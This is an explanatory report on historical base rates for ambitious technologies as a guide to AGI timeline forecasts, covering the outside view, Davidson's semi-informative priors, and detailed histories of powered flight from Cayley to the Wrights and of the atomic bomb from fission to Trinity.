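# How long ambitious technologies took: base rates from flight to fusion

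## What is being measured, and why forecasters want it

Ambitious technologies have taken very different lengths of time to arrive. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. Less than seven years later, in July 1945, the United States exploded an atomic bomb in New Mexico. Physicists soon began trying to control fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, but after about eighty years of research no power plant runs on it.

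Fission and fusion both draw energy from atomic nuclei, governments paid for both, and some of the same physicists worked on both. But a forecaster in 1946 who used the record of fission to predict how long fusion would take would have underestimated the time by a factor of more than ten, and the error has grown every year since.

To estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, some forecasters ask how long other ambitious technologies took, from the day someone clearly stated the goal to the day someone reached it. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

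### The outside view

Forecasters call this method the outside view, and its best-known illustration is a school textbook. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he assembled a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had not thought of those teams when he made his own optimistic guess minutes earlier. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

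The team made its first guesses by extrapolating from its own plan, chapters and pace, which Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the inside view. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside and starts from what happened in similar cases. This gives a baseline, which the forecaster can then adjust for the details. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, so its forecast should have been slightly worse than the baseline. People seldom start with the outside view unprompted. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

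The textbook story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke, because Fox was working from memory rather than a proper survey. Kahneman relies instead on the general argument that a properly chosen set of past cases gives a rough idea of where the answer lies. Choosing those cases is easy for a textbook, since other teams had written textbooks. No one has a list of earlier teams that were halfway to AGI, so a forecaster has to use looser comparisons. The phrase "outside view" also covers more than it once did, according to *Inside/Outside View*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

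### Why AGI forecasters look at old technologies

AI researchers stated their goal early. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues wrote in August 1955, asked for two months and ten men to study the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The workshop took place at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and most accounts date the field from that year. The proposal is also an example of the inside view. Its four signatories thought that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a single summer, and that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers' capacity, rather than the capacity itself.

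An inside view of AGI today needs answers to harder versions of the same questions: how much computation the task requires, which problems remain, and how far existing systems fall short. A forecaster can be wrong about any of these, or about which steps belong on the list. Tom Davidson gives this as a reason for a second approach in his *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of work he did for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since received one bulletin a year, with the number of researchers, the computation they used, and the news that AGI had not arrived. To estimate the probability of AGI by some later date, that person would have to rely almost entirely on how other fields fared when they set out to build something hard.

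The full report, Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, gives a simple way to turn such a record into a forecast by treating each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Suppose that, before any research began, the estimated chance of success in the first year was 1 in *N*. With Davidson's preferred settings, there is then a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years, so an estimate of how long such projects usually take determines *N*. Each year without success is mild evidence that the task is hard, so after *n* such years the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(*N* + *n*).

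Davidson's central choice was *N* = 300, which gives a 25 percent chance of success within the first hundred years of effort. Counting from 1956, and given no AGI by the end of 2020, this implies about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. With *N* = 50, which makes success as likely as not within the first fifty years, the chance is 12 percent. (Davidson's overall figure was 8 percent, mainly because he also allowed for rapid growth in researchers and computation.) He deliberately left out what AI systems can do, and offered these numbers as a starting point to be adjusted in light of that evidence. Within this model, the 4 and 12 percent figures differ only in the assumption about how long ambitious projects tend to take, which is why the historical record matters.

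The choice of 1956 as the start date has a fairly small effect unless one expected quick success. Davidson also tried 1945, the date he gives for the first digital computer, and 1650, when philosophers were beginning to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. His latest start date was 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's. Choosing 2000 in effect rejects the Dartmouth group's judgment that machine capacity was not the main obstacle. With *N* = 300, a start in 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent, and a start in 1650 lowers it to 2.3 percent. The spread is much wider for someone who expected quick success, because a long failure is then more surprising. With *N* = 50, the probability is 19 percent for a start in 2000 and 3.7 percent for a start in 1650.

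Choosing which past cases to count is a more serious problem. Davidson used four sets. The one he found most informative consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, for which he listed 11 successes with a median of 75 years. He had better data on mathematical conjectures, where an unsolved problem has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he gave them the least weight because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. His reviewers proposed other sets, including ancient ambitions, such as immortality and making gold cheaply from lead, and technologies timed from the first idea to its realization, such as computers from Babbage to Turing. Davidson calls all his arguments from such sets fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

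### Terms for dates and samples

Much of the disagreement about how long a technology took comes from people timing different things, so the terms need defining. A *reference class* is the set of past cases a forecaster takes a figure from, such as the curriculum teams that Fox could remember. A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened in that set. For example, 40 percent of Fox's teams never finished.

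A *posed goal* is a technological aim stated clearly enough for people to agree later whether anyone has reached it. John F. Kennedy posed one in May 1961, when he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to Earth before the decade was out. The *finish line* is the event that counts as reaching the goal, in this case the splashdown of the Apollo 11 crew in July 1969. Kennedy's wording left little room for argument about the finish line, but few goals are specified so clearly, and for many others the choice of finish line can change the measured time by decades.

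Two more dates fall between the posing of a goal and its finish line, or sometimes before both. The *technical opening* is the year someone first described in print a physical route to the goal, or the target that the technology must act on. For the atomic bomb it was 1939, when Hahn and Strassmann published their result. The *programme start* is the year a sustained effort with real resources began, which for AI is conventionally 1956. People had imagined thinking machines long before then, just as they had imagined trips to the moon long before Kennedy, so a duration measured from when people first imagined a technology will be far longer than one measured from the programme start.

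An *open goal* is one that nobody has reached yet, so we know only that it takes longer than the time elapsed so far. A fusion power plant, for example, takes more than about eighty years. Statisticians call such a case right-censored. *Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing the sample only from goals that people reached. If Fox had remembered only the teams that finished, he would have told Kahneman to expect the project to take seven to ten years and would not have warned him that it might fail.

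The bias distorts the typical duration as well as the chance of success. If 40 percent of teams never finish, half of all teams will have finished only once five in six of the eventual finishers have. So the median time for all of Fox's teams is longer than the median for the successful ones, and probably towards the ten-year end of his range. If more than half of the teams never finished, there would be no median time.

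### Three intervals

Studies of how long technologies take often measure one of three intervals, and flight has a figure for each. The first is the time from posing a goal to reaching it. For flight this was more than ninety years, since George Cayley set out the problem of heavier-than-air flight in print in 1809 and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The second is the time from when an invention first became feasible to when someone made it. For the aeroplane this was perhaps fifteen years, because a survey by the writer Brian Potter, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), puts the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s, once engines had become light enough for their power. The third is the time from invention to wide use. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates that passenger aviation reached the countries in its sample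 an average of 28 years after 1903, and air freight an average of 41.

This report covers the time from posing a goal to reaching it. The other two intervals measure different things, but it is easy to use their numbers by mistake. A short gap between feasibility and invention is reassuring only to someone who knows that the goal is already feasible, which is usually clear only in hindsight. In 1850, for example, nobody could have been sure that a light engine was the missing part for powered flight.

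The literature on adoption is larger and its figures are more precise. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) traced 13 products from the first laboratory test to the point where use, or installed capacity for power generation, reached a fifth of its peak. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 for the liquid-crystal television to 69 for the car. They start counting late. For solar power, they start with the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, although physicists had established the photovoltaic effect in the 1870s. They also left out technologies that failed, partly because good data existed for the successful ones. That choice is sensible for a policymaker who wants to know how soon a working device can cut emissions, but it makes the 32-year median useless as a base rate for goals that might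 never be achieved.

Sources can disagree even about when a technology was invented. Gross and colleagues date wind electricity from 1957, while Fink and colleagues date it from 1978, when a large turbine began work at Tvind in Denmark. The definition of AGI blurs invention and adoption because it includes a cost requirement. Software that matched people at every cognitive task but cost ten times as much would not qualify. The Wright brothers' aeroplane did not have to meet a similar requirement, and it counts as a success although it was no use to a paying passenger. The cost requirement places the arrival of AGI some way into what most histories would count as the period of adoption, so a comparison with first flights or first explosions will tend to make AGI look nearer than the definition allows.

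### The cases

The cases below are the ones people usually cite when they argue about AGI: flight, the atomic bomb, fusion, the moon landing, cancer, vaccines and computers. They are not a random sample. People remember the bomb and the moon landing for being fast and spectacular, and fusion because its lateness is a standing joke. The list includes unfinished goals, such as fusion power and an HIV vaccine, because leaving them out would ignore the possibility of failure, as Kahneman's team did until it heard Fox's answer.

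Including famous goals that remain unmet only partly corrects the selection bias. Many other goals must have had funding and advocates for a few years and then been forgotten, and nobody cites those in arguments about AGI. The best check is a list written before the outcomes were known, so prizes and old sets of predictions belong alongside the individual histories.

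## Heavier-than-air flight, from Cayley to the Wright brothers

Before 1799, people who tried to fly mostly copied birds, building flapping wings that had to both hold the machine up and drive it forward. That year George Cayley, a Yorkshire baronet, engraved a small silver disc with a design for a machine that had a fixed wing to hold it up, separate paddles to push it along and a tail to steer it. On the back he drew the force of air on a tilted surface, split into lift, which holds the machine up, and drag, which holds it back. Ackroyd (2011), in *Sir George Cayley*, counts this as the invention of the aeroplane.

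In 1804 Cayley put a one-foot-square plate on a rotating arm, turned the arm with a weight that fell down the stairwell of his house, and measured the lift at different angles. The same year he flew a model glider made from a kite and a stick. By 1809 he had built a glider with 300 square feet of surface, which sometimes lifted a person running with it and carried him several yards.

Cayley published *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) because newspapers had reported that a watchmaker named Degen had flown in Vienna, leaving out the balloon that supported most of his weight. Cayley reduced the whole problem of flight to making "a surface support a given weight" by applying power against the resistance of the air. In his example, a man and machine weighing 200 pounds, with 200 square feet of wing tilted at six degrees, would stay up at 35 feet per second if pushed forward with a force of about 21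 pounds.

People had wanted to fly for thousands of years, but Cayley gave engineers a goal they could check, with a weight, a wing area, a speed and a thrust. His published work also described a physical way to reach that goal, so 1809 is the date of both the posed goal and the technical opening.

Cayley expected success soon. He wrote that people would travel by air with their families and goods at 20 to 100 miles per hour, and that they needed only an engine with more power for its weight than an animal's muscles. He thought a light steam engine would be enough, and estimated that it would weigh 163 pounds per horsepower, including an hour's coal and water. By the figures in his own example, this engine was too heavy to lift itself. A push of 21 pounds at 35 feet per second takes about 1.3 horsepower, so each horsepower supports only about 150 pounds. Degen seems to have misled him. Cayley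 reasoned that if one man's strength could raise one man, an engine with the strength of six men and the weight of one could raise five passengers.

### Lift, power and control

Cayley's design let later inventors work on lift, power and control separately. They had to measure lift because the accepted theory was badly wrong. Under a rule derived from Newton's work, the force on a tilted plate varied with the square of the sine of its angle. At six degrees, this gives about 1 percent of the force on a plate that faces the wind squarely, while the French experiments that Cayley cited gave 40 percent. In 1871 the English engineer Francis Wenham built the first wind tunnel and found far more lift at shallow angles than the theory predicted. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift of curved wings and published his results in 1889. From 1891 he made about 2,000 glides, steering by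 swinging his body. In August 1896 he lost control during a glide and died of his injuries.

Ackroyd reports that engines had to become more than ten times lighter for their power than Cayley's estimate before practical flight was possible, which is why Brian Potter dates feasibility to the late 1880s. The Wrights seem to have disagreed. In a 1905 letter that appears to be theirs, reproduced on the history blog Early French Flight (2017), they called it "quite wrong" that a lack of light motors had prevented flight. They claimed that engines designed fifty years earlier would have been good enough, given their own efficient wings and propellers and their methods of balance and steering.

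The Wrights were right that the engine an aeroplane needs depends on the rest of the aeroplane, though they had a motive to stress the parts they had invented. They said that a good design could carry 30 kilograms (66 pounds) per horsepower at the speed of a bird. Cayley's engine of 1809 would still have been too heavy for its power. But if they were right that the engines of the 1850s were powerful enough for their weight, the aeroplane was about fifty years overdue in 1903 rather than fifteen.

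Most inventors underestimated the problem of control. An aeroplane can tip its nose up or down (pitch), swing it left or right (yaw), or drop one wing (roll). Cayley's tail dealt with the first two, and he believed he had already achieved "perfect steadiness, safety, and steerage". Others tried to build machines that balanced themselves. Some hung the weight far below the wings, but the machine then swung like a pendulum. Others set the wings in a shallow V, as Cayley had done in 1808, which helped in calm air. Lilienthal could shift his weight, but none of these methods gave a pilot enough control over roll.

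By September 1901, Wilbur Wright thought that balance and steering were the only serious obstacle left. In a lecture quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, a chapter from an old history of flight, he said that men already knew how to build good enough wings, engines and propellers, and that once this problem was solved, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". But his own glider had shown that summer that wings were not yet good enough.

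### The Wrights and Langley

Wilbur and Orville Wright made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. They began serious work in 1899, when Wilbur asked the Smithsonian Institution for literature on flight and tested wing warping, a way to control roll, on a five-foot kite. With wing warping, the pilot twists the wings so that one side meets the air at a steeper angle, gains lift and rises. They took a glider to Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1900 and flew it mostly as a kite. A larger glider in 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and when they warped the wings it sometimes swung the wrong way.

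The Wright brothers had calculated lift by multiplying four numbers: the wing area, the square of the airspeed, a coefficient from Lilienthal's table for the angle of the wing, and a constant for the pressure of air on a flat plate. The usual value of the constant, 0.005 in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, went back to the engineer John Smeaton in 1759. In the autumn of 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel six feet long and tested up to 200 small wings in it. Their balance compared the force on each wing with the force on flat plates, so the results did not depend on Smeaton's constant. Lilienthal's table was roughly right for the wing shape he had used. From their glider measurements, the Wrights put the constant at about 0.0033, so the standard value overstated lift by about half. Much of the remaining gap between the calculated lift and what their gliders produced came from the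 shape of their wings.

By 1901, a better constant for air resistance had been in print for 92 years. Cayley reported in 1809 that a one-foot-square plate meets a pound of resistance at 23.6 feet per second, while Smeaton had put the speed at 21. In the Wrights' units, Cayley's figure gives a constant of about 0.0039, which is closer to their value than to Smeaton's.

The Wrights' 1902 glider had longer, narrower wings and, after some trials, a movable rudder linked to the wing warping, which stopped the machine from swinging the wrong way. By the end of October they had made hundreds of glides with control over pitch, yaw and roll. Control was the last of the three problems to be solved, about a year after the lift figures. The engine was a smaller job. No manufacturer would supply one, so their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built it in about six weeks. It weighed roughly 180 pounds and produced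 about 12 horsepower. That is 15 pounds per horsepower, less than a tenth of Cayley's figure.

On 17 December 1903 the brothers made four flights. Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds, Wilbur about 175 feet in about the same time, and Orville about 200 feet in 15 seconds. Wilbur then flew 852 feet in 59 seconds. He was flying into a strong wind, so he travelled over half a mile relative to the air, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*.

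Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had seemed much more likely to succeed than the Wrights. His unmanned steam-powered models flew more than half a mile in 1896, and in 1898 the US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification backed a machine to carry a man. *The Langley Airship*, his statement to the press, also lists private money and a Smithsonian endowment as sources of funding. The machine, called the Aerodrome, fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 with his assistant Charles Manly aboard. On 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, it shot upward, turned over and fell into the river again.

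By the usual figures, Langley received $50,000 from the Army and about $20,000 from the Smithsonian, while the Wrights spent less than $1,000, not counting their time. Langley also had the better engine, which produced about 50 horsepower and weighed some 200 pounds. But he had gone straight from models to a powered machine with a pilot aboard, and the pilot, Manly, had no flying experience. Langley blamed the launching gear for the Aerodrome's failure, and others have blamed a weak frame. The machine never stayed up long enough to show whether Manly could have controlled it.

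### What the pessimists claimed

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of the time, argued against flight in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) by comparing two flying machines of the same design, one twice as big as the other in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must support twice the weight. He concluded that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force.

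The scaling law is correct, but Newcomb's conclusion does not follow from it. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support itself by flying about 41 percent faster. This takes more power per pound, so any given combination of design, engine and material has a maximum size. Finding that size requires numbers, and Newcomb gave none, although Cayley had worked through a 200-pound example in 1809. The law also applies only to enlarged copies of one design, as Alexander Graham Bell pointed out and Newcomb conceded in the version of his argument he published in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

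In October 1903 Newcomb also objected that only speed keeps an aeroplane up, and asked of its pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). Lilienthal and the Wrights had already landed gliders thousands of times. Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests, though. He compared flight to squaring the circle, but added that past experience did not prove flight impossible. He thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would discover natural forces that could carry them between continents faster than a bird. He was wrong to think that flight had to wait for such a discovery.

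Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* traces these remarks to the original article, but finds no source for the much-repeated line in which he calls flight "utterly impossible". By 1906 the Wrights had flown for half an hour at a time, yet Newcomb made a nearly as strong claim in his book of that year. He wrote that the case against long flights with known materials and forces was as complete as the proof of any physical fact could be.

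The *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, mocked Langley's first crash and made a joking forecast about human flight. The writer supposed that birds had taken a thousand to ten thousand years to evolve flight, and gave mathematicians and mechanics one to ten million years, provided that they could also overcome the relation between weight and strength in materials. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. A magazine article, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, defended Langley and regretted the newspapers' tone.

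Wilbur Wright's own forecast is the most striking, but the evidence for it is thin. In 1908 he told the Aéro-Club de France that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a post replying to two writers on AI risk who cite the remark, points out that the only source is Wilbur's memory seven years later, and that he may have been exaggerating or venting frustration. A commenter objected that the post offers no evidence for either possibility. Wilbur's lecture of September 1901 provides some evidence, since it does not sound like someone who thought success was fifty years away. The wind tunnel that he and Orville built that autumn provides more.

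These forecasts are famous because they failed quickly, so they cannot show how often experts are too pessimistic. People quote Cayley's prediction that flight would come "soon" much less, though it was wrong by most of a century.

### How long flight took

The time from posing the goal to reaching it was 94 years. Other starting points give very different answers.

| Start | Years to December 1903 |
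|---|---|
| 1799: Cayley separates lift from propulsion | 104 |
| 1809: Cayley publishes the problem | 94 |
| 1871: Wenham builds a wind tunnel | 32 |
| 1891: Lilienthal begins gliding | 12 |
| 1898: the US Army funds Langley | 5 |
| 1899: the Wrights begin | 4 |

For long stretches of those 94 years, very few people worked on the problem. Cayley complained that one man with other things to do could not make adequate progress. The 94 years are therefore best treated as an overestimate of how long a well-funded field takes.

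The four-year figure is misleading in the other direction. The Wrights started with Lilienthal's tables and the lesson of his death. We also time them rather than another team because they succeeded, so using four years as the base rate introduces survivorship bias in the choice of team rather than the choice of goal. A forecaster looking for a serious attempt at flight in 1899 would have found Langley, who had the Army's money and the Smithsonian's support, but his machine never flew.

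The choice of end date matters much less. The time from Cayley's paper is 87 years if it ends with Langley's unmanned models of 1896, and 96 if it ends with the Wrights' first practical aeroplane, which could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour by October 1905. The brothers did not fly in public until 1908, but Alberto Santos-Dumont flew a powered aeroplane before crowds in Paris in the autumn of 1906. Anyone waiting for a public demonstration would have thought that flight had not been achieved until nearly three years after the Wrights' first powered flight.

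## The atomic bomb, from the discovery of fission to Trinity

Physicists knew by 1903 that atoms held an enormous store of energy, but they had no idea how to release it. People trying to fly, by contrast, had known for a century what they wanted to build and mostly lacked the means. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces four decades of speculation about atomic energy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. By 1914 H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford was telling an American audience that the idea did not look promising.

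Rutherford had good reasons to doubt that atoms could be a practical source of energy. Nobody had found a way to speed up radioactive decay, and the decay of one atom does not set off the next. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that their machine used far more energy than it produced.

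In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a way round this. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off the same reaction in two more atoms, then four, and so on, with no further input of energy. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element, if any, would behave this way.

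In December 1938, Hahn and Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons in Berlin when they unexpectedly found barium, an element a little over half as heavy, in their sample. The physicist Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over the Christmas holidays that the uranium nucleus had split, and Frisch confirmed it by experiment in January 1939. By that spring, teams in Paris and New York had shown that each split releases more than one new neutron on average, so uranium was the element Szilard had been looking for.

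### How little science was missing

A chain reaction grows only if, on average, more than one of the neutrons from each split splits another nucleus. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the amount at which each split leads, on average, to one more. The reaction dies out in a smaller lump and grows in a larger one. Uranium can sustain a chain reaction at room temperature, whereas controlled fusion needs fuel hotter than the centre of the sun.

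Natural uranium will not explode, because only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most of the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. In the autumn of 1939, Rudolf Peierls, a German-born theorist at the University of Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass of a pure material, but he put no numbers into it. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. They put rough values into the formula and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

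In their memorandum of March 1940, Frisch and Peierls told the British government that a uranium-235 bomb could destroy the centre of a big city. They pointed out that all the theoretical data were already published, so German scientists might be working on the same idea. They thought the only uncertainty was the critical size, which they put at "roughly a pound or so".

Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of more than 75. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) traces the error to their ignoring how neutrons bounce off nuclei and assuming that uranium-235 was twenty times easier to split than the measurements of 1940 implied. Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still calls their analysis fundamentally sound. That seems fair, because a larger critical mass made the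 bomb more expensive but not impossible. The mistake may even have helped, since nobody had isolated a single gram of uranium-235 in early 1940 and a request for 46 kilograms might have failed.

After 1940, the bomb was limited mostly by engineering, but some science remained. Chemists in California did not identify plutonium, the other material the United States would use, until early 1941, and one of its properties nearly wrecked the project in 1944.

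### From a pound of uranium to an industry

The MAUD Committee (1941), which the British set up to study the memorandum, began with "more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 it had concluded that a bomb could be built with about 25 pounds of uranium-235. It estimated that a plant to make enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It also saw that, unusually, nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. Even the smallest possible nuclear explosion needed a critical mass, and therefore a factory to produce the material, whereas the Wrights could test their ideas on kites and gliders.

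The United States had been moving slowly. President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's letter about the danger of a bomb in October 1939, but by 1941 most American work was aimed at producing power. According to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British findings did much to change this, because they contained actual plans from scientists whom American officials trusted. By November 1941 the Academy Committee on Uranium (1941), a group advising the American government, thought fission weapons might dominate military action within a few years.

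The same group had made one very good forecast earlier that year. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton gave better than even odds of a chain reaction in natural uranium, perhaps within 18 months, if the work had enough support. (Slowed neutrons are less likely to be lost to uranium-238, so a reactor can use natural uranium, although a bomb cannot.) Enrico Fermi's team achieved the chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a stack of graphite and uranium that produced about half a watt.

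By then the Army had started building. It created the Manhattan Engineer District, usually called the Manhattan Project, in August 1942, and chose its main site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the following month. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found from the project's records that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was so high that he estimates about half a million people, or one American in 250, took part before the war ended. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand workers at most. Official figures that a reader posted below his article show spending of $16 million in 1942 and $939 million in 1944.

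Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the cost of each part up to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
| Oak Ridge: thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Oak Ridge: everything else | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford: plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
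| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Materials, heavy water and overhead | 167 | 9% |
| Total | 1,890 | |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material, accounted for more than four-fifths of the spending. Los Alamos and the separate budget for research and development together accounted for less than a tenth. The total was large but affordable, at a little under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. Brookings puts spending on tanks at about three times the bomb project's total.

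### Paying for several routes at once

The two kinds of uranium are almost identical chemically, so separating them means exploiting a weight difference of about 1 percent. The MAUD report recommended gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through very fine barriers. It dismissed electromagnetic separation, thermal diffusion, the centrifuge and plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium-238.

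The Americans cut back the centrifuge but built full-scale plants for the other four methods, without knowing which would work. None of the three uranium plants could produce bomb material fast enough alone, so in 1945 Oak Ridge passed uranium through all of them in turn. Hanford's reactors supplied the plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb. If the United States had followed the British advice and backed only gaseous diffusion, it would probably have had no bomb by August 1945. The British budget of £5 million would also have been far too small. It was worth about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate, and the American diffusion plant, though different in design, cost about 25 times that.

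Los Alamos made a similar bet on the design of the bomb. It first planned to use a gun to fire one piece of material into another, for both uranium and plutonium. In the spring and summer of 1944, tests showed that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for this to work, because the reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. By then Hanford was well on the way to completion, and it might produce plutonium that nobody could use.

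A small group at Los Alamos had been studying another approach, implosion, since 1943. In August 1944 the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised much of the staff around it, while a smaller team finished the gun design for uranium. The scientists were confident enough in the uranium bomb to skip a full test. They were much less sure about implosion, so on 16 July 1945 they tested an implosion device in the New Mexico desert under the code name Trinity. The device exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

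The plan for the bomb did not go smoothly. The material was ready about a year and a half later than the MAUD Committee had estimated, one of the two designs failed, and the main recommended route was not enough. The project could absorb these setbacks because its leaders had funded alternatives before they knew they needed them.

### The other programmes

Germany had a head start because its chemists had discovered fission. From the spring of 1940 it devoted a large part of a Berlin research institute to uranium. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the work. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In Japan the army and navy each supported a small project, and neither separated a useful amount of uranium-235. The Soviet Union began a modest effort during the war and tested a bomb in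 August 1949, with help from spies in the American project. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, close to the American total.

One forecaster, looking for precedents for AGI, made a rough tally of every country that has tried to get the bomb. Of the 34 countries listed, 9 succeeded, or about a quarter. The successful ones took 14 years on average, with a standard deviation of 13 years. The unsuccessful ones tried for an average of 20 years.

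These numbers need careful reading. The history of 6 of the 25 failures is uncertain, and the averages exclude them. The tally relies partly on a compendium whose own compiler suspects it contains errors. The tally also seems to count as successes only countries that have the bomb today. That would leave out South Africa, which built several weapons before giving them up. "Trying" covers everything from Israel's determined programme to a Swiss study commission that produced little except recommendations. Many countries stopped because they decided they did not want a bomb, or because they could rely on an ally's for protection.

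Every country that started after August 1945 also knew that a bomb was possible, so the tally is better evidence of how often governments complete such a project than of how long a first attempt takes. The only first attempts were the wartime programmes, and of the American, German and Japanese efforts, only the American one succeeded.

### What Rutherford, Einstein and Fermi said

Writers on AI risk often use the bomb to show that experts can badly misjudge what is coming. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933 and that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. He also notes that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was running the first reactor four years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, uses the same cases to argue that there may be no clear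 warning before AGI exists. He suggests that even when Fermi's reactor was running, most people outside the project would have thought nuclear energy was fifty years away.

Rutherford's remark was narrower than the anecdote suggests. In the wording Badash and colleagues give, it applied only to people who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". It was correct as a judgement of the Cockcroft and Walton experiment. Einstein made a similar remark in December 1934, when reporters at a meeting in Pittsburgh asked him whether people could ever convert matter into energy for practical purposes. *Einstein's Theory*, a newspaper report from early 1935, quotes him as beginning his answer with "I am no prophet". He is said to have compared the attempt to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds, which is a reasonable description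 of firing protons at nuclei.

Michael Aird's reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, argues that the record of failed forecasts is weaker than people usually make it sound. He notes that Ord's footnotes contain most of the qualifications. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the forecast contributed to its own failure. Rutherford may also have been hiding a real worry about weapons. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Things with a ten percent chance do happen, so Fermi may have been well calibrated but chosen his words poorly. The bomb surprised the public in 1945, but the American project was secret, and the British, German and Soviet governments knew that such a weapon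 might be possible.

Aird's more important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky could have found a handful of failed forecasts even if experts are usually right. The objection applies equally to the famous forecasts about flight, which people remember because they failed.

Some commenters were not persuaded. One argued that technology looks less predictable if a forecast can provoke someone to prove it wrong. Another said that Fermi's exact percentage hardly matters, because he still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, and the facts that would have settled the question were not yet available. The second point fits the history, since Fermi seems to have made his remark before experiments in spring 1939 showed how many neutrons each fission releases.

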